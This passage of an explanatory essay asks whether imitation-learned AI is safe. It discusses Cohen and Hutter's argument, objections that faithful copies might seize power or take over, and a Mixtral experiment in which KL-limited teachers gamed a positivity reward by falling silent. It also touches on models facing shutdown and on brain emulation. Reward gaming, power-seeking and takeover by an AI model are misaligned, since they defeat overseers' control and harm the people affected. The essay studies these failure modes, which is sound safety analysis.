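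This calculation counts only decisions on which the two kinds of planning disagree. Cohen and Hutter think they disagree almost everywhere, since nobody tries to take over the world to make sure of finishing a task. But a shop manager has no means of taking over the world, so an unlimited planner in her job might order stock much as she does. Her records would then fit both kinds of planning. Some differences would probably remain, because an unlimited planner would presumably never leave work early.

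Krueger has also suggested that a neural network might learn to plan in general before it learns the limits of human planning, leaving a dangerous period in between. If so, the danger is greatest when a developer stops training early or has few records of the person. He is unsure how much the problem matters. He notes that small errors in the copy may be harmless and that developers could choose models that can't plan in this way.

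### What people would do with more power

Yoshua Bengio's warning about imitation, mentioned earlier, applies even to a perfect copy. People have their own goals, and many will deceive others or gather power to reach them. An accurate imitation would do the same. A language model has learned from people of every kind, so an unlucky prompt can lead it to imitate a malicious one. Telling the model to be truthful doesn't guarantee that it will be, because some people who promise to tell the truth lie anyway, and a good predictor of what people say will reflect that.

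Billions of people have had these drives and none has gained total control, which seems to support Cohen and Hutter, but the reason may be that nobody was able to. Matthew Barnett raised this objection to the argument, though he agreed with its conclusion, in a comment on an earlier version of *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that Grilo (2024) posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. We have no data on what people would do with power over everyone else. Barnett thinks imitators are probably safe because they will be too weak to take over, not because they will have good motives, and that weakness may not last.

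Grilo replied that most people don't try very hard to become powerful. Someone who suddenly received $10 million would be more likely to invest it than to risk it trying to get $10 trillion. People also tend to gain power gradually, and a good imitation would too. Barnett answered that gradual gains reflect what people can do, not what they want. He expected that at least a tenth of people would take $10 trillion without broad consent, given the chance.

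Neither of them had survey evidence, but Barnett's distinction seems logically right to me, and it weakens the first step of Cohen and Hutter's argument. The second step is less affected, because even a tyrant usually wants subjects, and human extinction would include his own family. The argument therefore gives more reason to expect that a faithful copy wouldn't cause extinction than that it wouldn't become a tyrant.

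A copy could also work faster than its original, search through far more options and run as thousands of instances that share information. Suppose a manager makes 50 decisions a day and abuses her authority in one out of 10,000, or about once every 200 working days. A thousand perfectly faithful copies, each working ten times as fast, would make 500,000 decisions a day and, at the same rate, abuse their authority 50 times a day.

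The copies would also face situations that no person has faced. In the shutdown tests described earlier, for example, models learned that the company would delete them at the end of the day. When the record of a person doesn't cover a situation, the model has to rely on what it has learned about similar people, which is how narrow training can lead to a wider change of character.

### A thousand copies of one person

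Grilo also replies that power would be divided among many imitators. New inventions usually spread through the economy, so a copy that tried to take over would face opposition from other AIs as well as from people.

This works better if the copies come from different people. By Barnett's figure of a tenth, if 1,000 AIs were each copied from a different person chosen at random, about 100 would seize the money if they could, and the other 900 could oppose them. If all 1,000 were copies of one random person, there would be a 90% chance that none would seize it and a 10% chance that all would, leaving no copies to object. The expected number that would seize it is 100 in both cases.

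The person probably wouldn't be chosen at random either. Someone who wants a thousand copies of himself running a company may be fonder of power than most people are. In the same discussion, Geoffrey Miller raised the worse possibility that some people want humanity to die out. Even a faithful copy of one of them would break the second step of Cohen and Hutter's argument.

Copying one person has an advantage too, if the developer chooses well. Suppose one demonstrator in 1,000 would do something terrible in a certain kind of crisis. At a temperature of 1, a model of the whole group would do it about once in 1,000 such crises, so the chance of it happening at least once in 1,000 crises is about 63%. A copy of one decent person might never do it. A low temperature would also keep the group's model from doing it, but would strengthen flaws the demonstrators share. However, it is hard to know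 how the chosen person would behave in a crisis nobody has seen her face.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda made this dependence on the demonstrator precise in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2022). Their imitator asks the demonstrator for help when it is uncertain what she would do. They proved that if an event is unlikely when the demonstrator acts the whole time, there is a limit on how likely it can be when the imitator acts instead. Requests for help also quickly become rarer.

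The theorem compares the copy with the demonstrator in the same position, so it doesn't show whether she would be safe there. Asking her for help also becomes awkward when the copy is much faster than she is, since a decision that takes the copy a second might have to wait until she wakes up.

### Why the argument covers only pure imitators

Cohen and Hutter consider imitators far less dangerous than systems trained by reinforcement learning to be as competent as possible. Developers often combine the two methods, as in RLHF, where a penalty keeps the model close to the imitator it started as. They hope the improved model will do nothing that the people it learned to imitate wouldn't do.

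Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show why this hope can fail. The usual measure of distance between a new model π and an imitator β is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(π‖β) = Σ π(*y*) × log [π(*y*)/β(*y*)]

The sum runs over the possible actions *y*. The distance is large if the new model often takes actions that the imitator gives a very low probability.

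Suppose a bookkeeper would never forge a signature. No finite record can prove this, so a careful imitator might give forgery a probability of 1 in 1,000 when a signature is missing. The imitator is still an excellent copy, because the distance from the bookkeeper to the imitator is only 0.001. A model that forges the signature every time is infinitely far from the bookkeeper, but only 6.9 (the natural logarithm of 1,000) from the imitator. If the developer allows a distance of 10 from the imitator, the model can forge.

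Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this for an idealised imitator, ξ. It considers every explanation of people's behaviour that a computer program could express and gives more weight to shorter programs. One such explanation is that people act as recorded until some event *E*, and from then on do whatever earns the most reward. If *E* has never happened, the record can't count against this explanation. So for any reward *U*, there is a nearly optimal way of acting, π, with

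KL(π‖ξ) < *c* × [*K*(*U*) + *K*(*E*) + *K*(*n*) + *d*]

*K* is the length of the shortest program that describes something, and *c* and *d* are constants. The number *n* is the reward that π aims for, multiplied by the probability the imitator assigned to everything that has happened so far. If these all have short descriptions, a small allowance is enough for the model to pursue reward almost without restraint.

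The formula doesn't include the amount of training data. With more data, there are fewer simple events that have never happened, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the benefit grows extremely slowly. They compare the problem to that of self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The result need not contradict the defence of imitation by Cohen and Hutter, who worked on both papers. An imitator without further training rarely takes unlikely actions, but reinforcement learning can make an unlikely action almost certain if it earns reward.

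Cohen and colleagues looked for this effect in a real language model, Mixtral. They trained it to play a teacher in a written conversation with a second copy playing the student, and rewarded it more when the student's replies sounded more positive. They limited the teacher's total distance from the original Mixtral to 10 or 20 over the conversation.

The teachers learned to say nothing. When a teacher was silent, the student tended to be silent too, and the scoring program counted this as neutral, so the teacher reliably earned a middling reward. The first few silences used up much of the allowance. Later ones used little of it, because the original model also predicted more silence once the pattern had begun. With an allowance of 10, the model can adopt any behaviour that the imitator gives a probability of at least 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations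 in the training data has a teacher who keeps ignoring a student.

Another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared the conversations. It chose the original model's conversations 85% of the time with an allowance of 10 and 89% of the time with an allowance of 20. Making the conversations longer without increasing the allowance did not reduce the share of silent replies.

The experiment shows that a model can stay close to an imitator by the standard measure while behaving in a way that hardly any of the imitated people would. But silence is a mild failure, and the results come from only six trained teachers. The experiment also didn't test the theory's claim that the most rewarding behaviour is usually simple.

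According to Cohen and colleagues, all the leading language models combine prediction with reinforcement learning in this way. Cohen and Hutter's argument therefore doesn't cover these models or digital twins made by prompting them. It applies better to the models of individual chess players, which learned only to predict moves.

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with the cautious one from 2022. It takes each action with the lowest probability given by any explanation that is still plausible, and asks for help with the remaining probability. If the chance of forgery is 0, 0.1% and 1% under three such explanations, the imitator forges with probability 0, acts honestly 99% of the time, and asks the bookkeeper the other 1%. With forgery at 0, a model with any finite allowance can't forge at all.

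This protection holds as long as the true explanation of the bookkeeper's behaviour is among the plausible ones. Nobody yet knows a practical way to build such an imitator, and Cohen and colleagues expect this approach to limit how far a model can surpass people. The protection rules out only what the bookkeeper would never do, so if she would forge a signature to save her job, the model might too.

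### Simulating the whole brain

The most faithful copy would be a brain emulation, a computer simulation detailed enough to reproduce how a particular person's brain works. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) lists three reasons the philosopher Nick Bostrom has given for thinking emulation is a safer route to advanced AI: we have long experience of understanding people, an emulation should have human values, and the huge investment in scanning equipment would give us time to prepare.

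*NeuroAI for AI Safety* also raises doubts about each reason. We may not be able to understand a mind that runs much faster than ours. An emulation that inherits human values may also inherit aggression and a desire for power. Progress could be sudden if rough early simulations helped researchers build better ones. Still, an emulation would be an improvement if it were safer than the alternatives.

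A perfect emulation would avoid the copying errors that worry Krueger, but it wouldn't address Barnett's concern. Whoever controlled it could duplicate it, speed it up or delete it, and no human has lived under those conditions.

A less demanding approach is to train a model on recordings of a person's brain activity as well as their behaviour. The recordings might show causes that behaviour alone doesn't, such as whether the nervous driver brakes from fright or from habit. It is unclear whether they would make the model safer. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* describes it as an assumption, still in need of testing, that brain data would steer a model towards safe behaviour.

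Emulating a human brain is far beyond current technology. Mapping the connections in one would cost about $20–59 trillion, based on extrapolation from today's electron microscopy, though newer optical methods might bring this below $1 billion within ten years. The map would also leave out much of what determines how the brain works, including the strength of many connections and the rules by which they change. *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (The Transmitter, November 2026) describes a plan to model the human brain with data that scientists will collect over five years, and notes doubts about whether it is feasible or useful.

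The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. The report is mainly technical and doesn't address whether an emulation would keep the personality of the person it copies.
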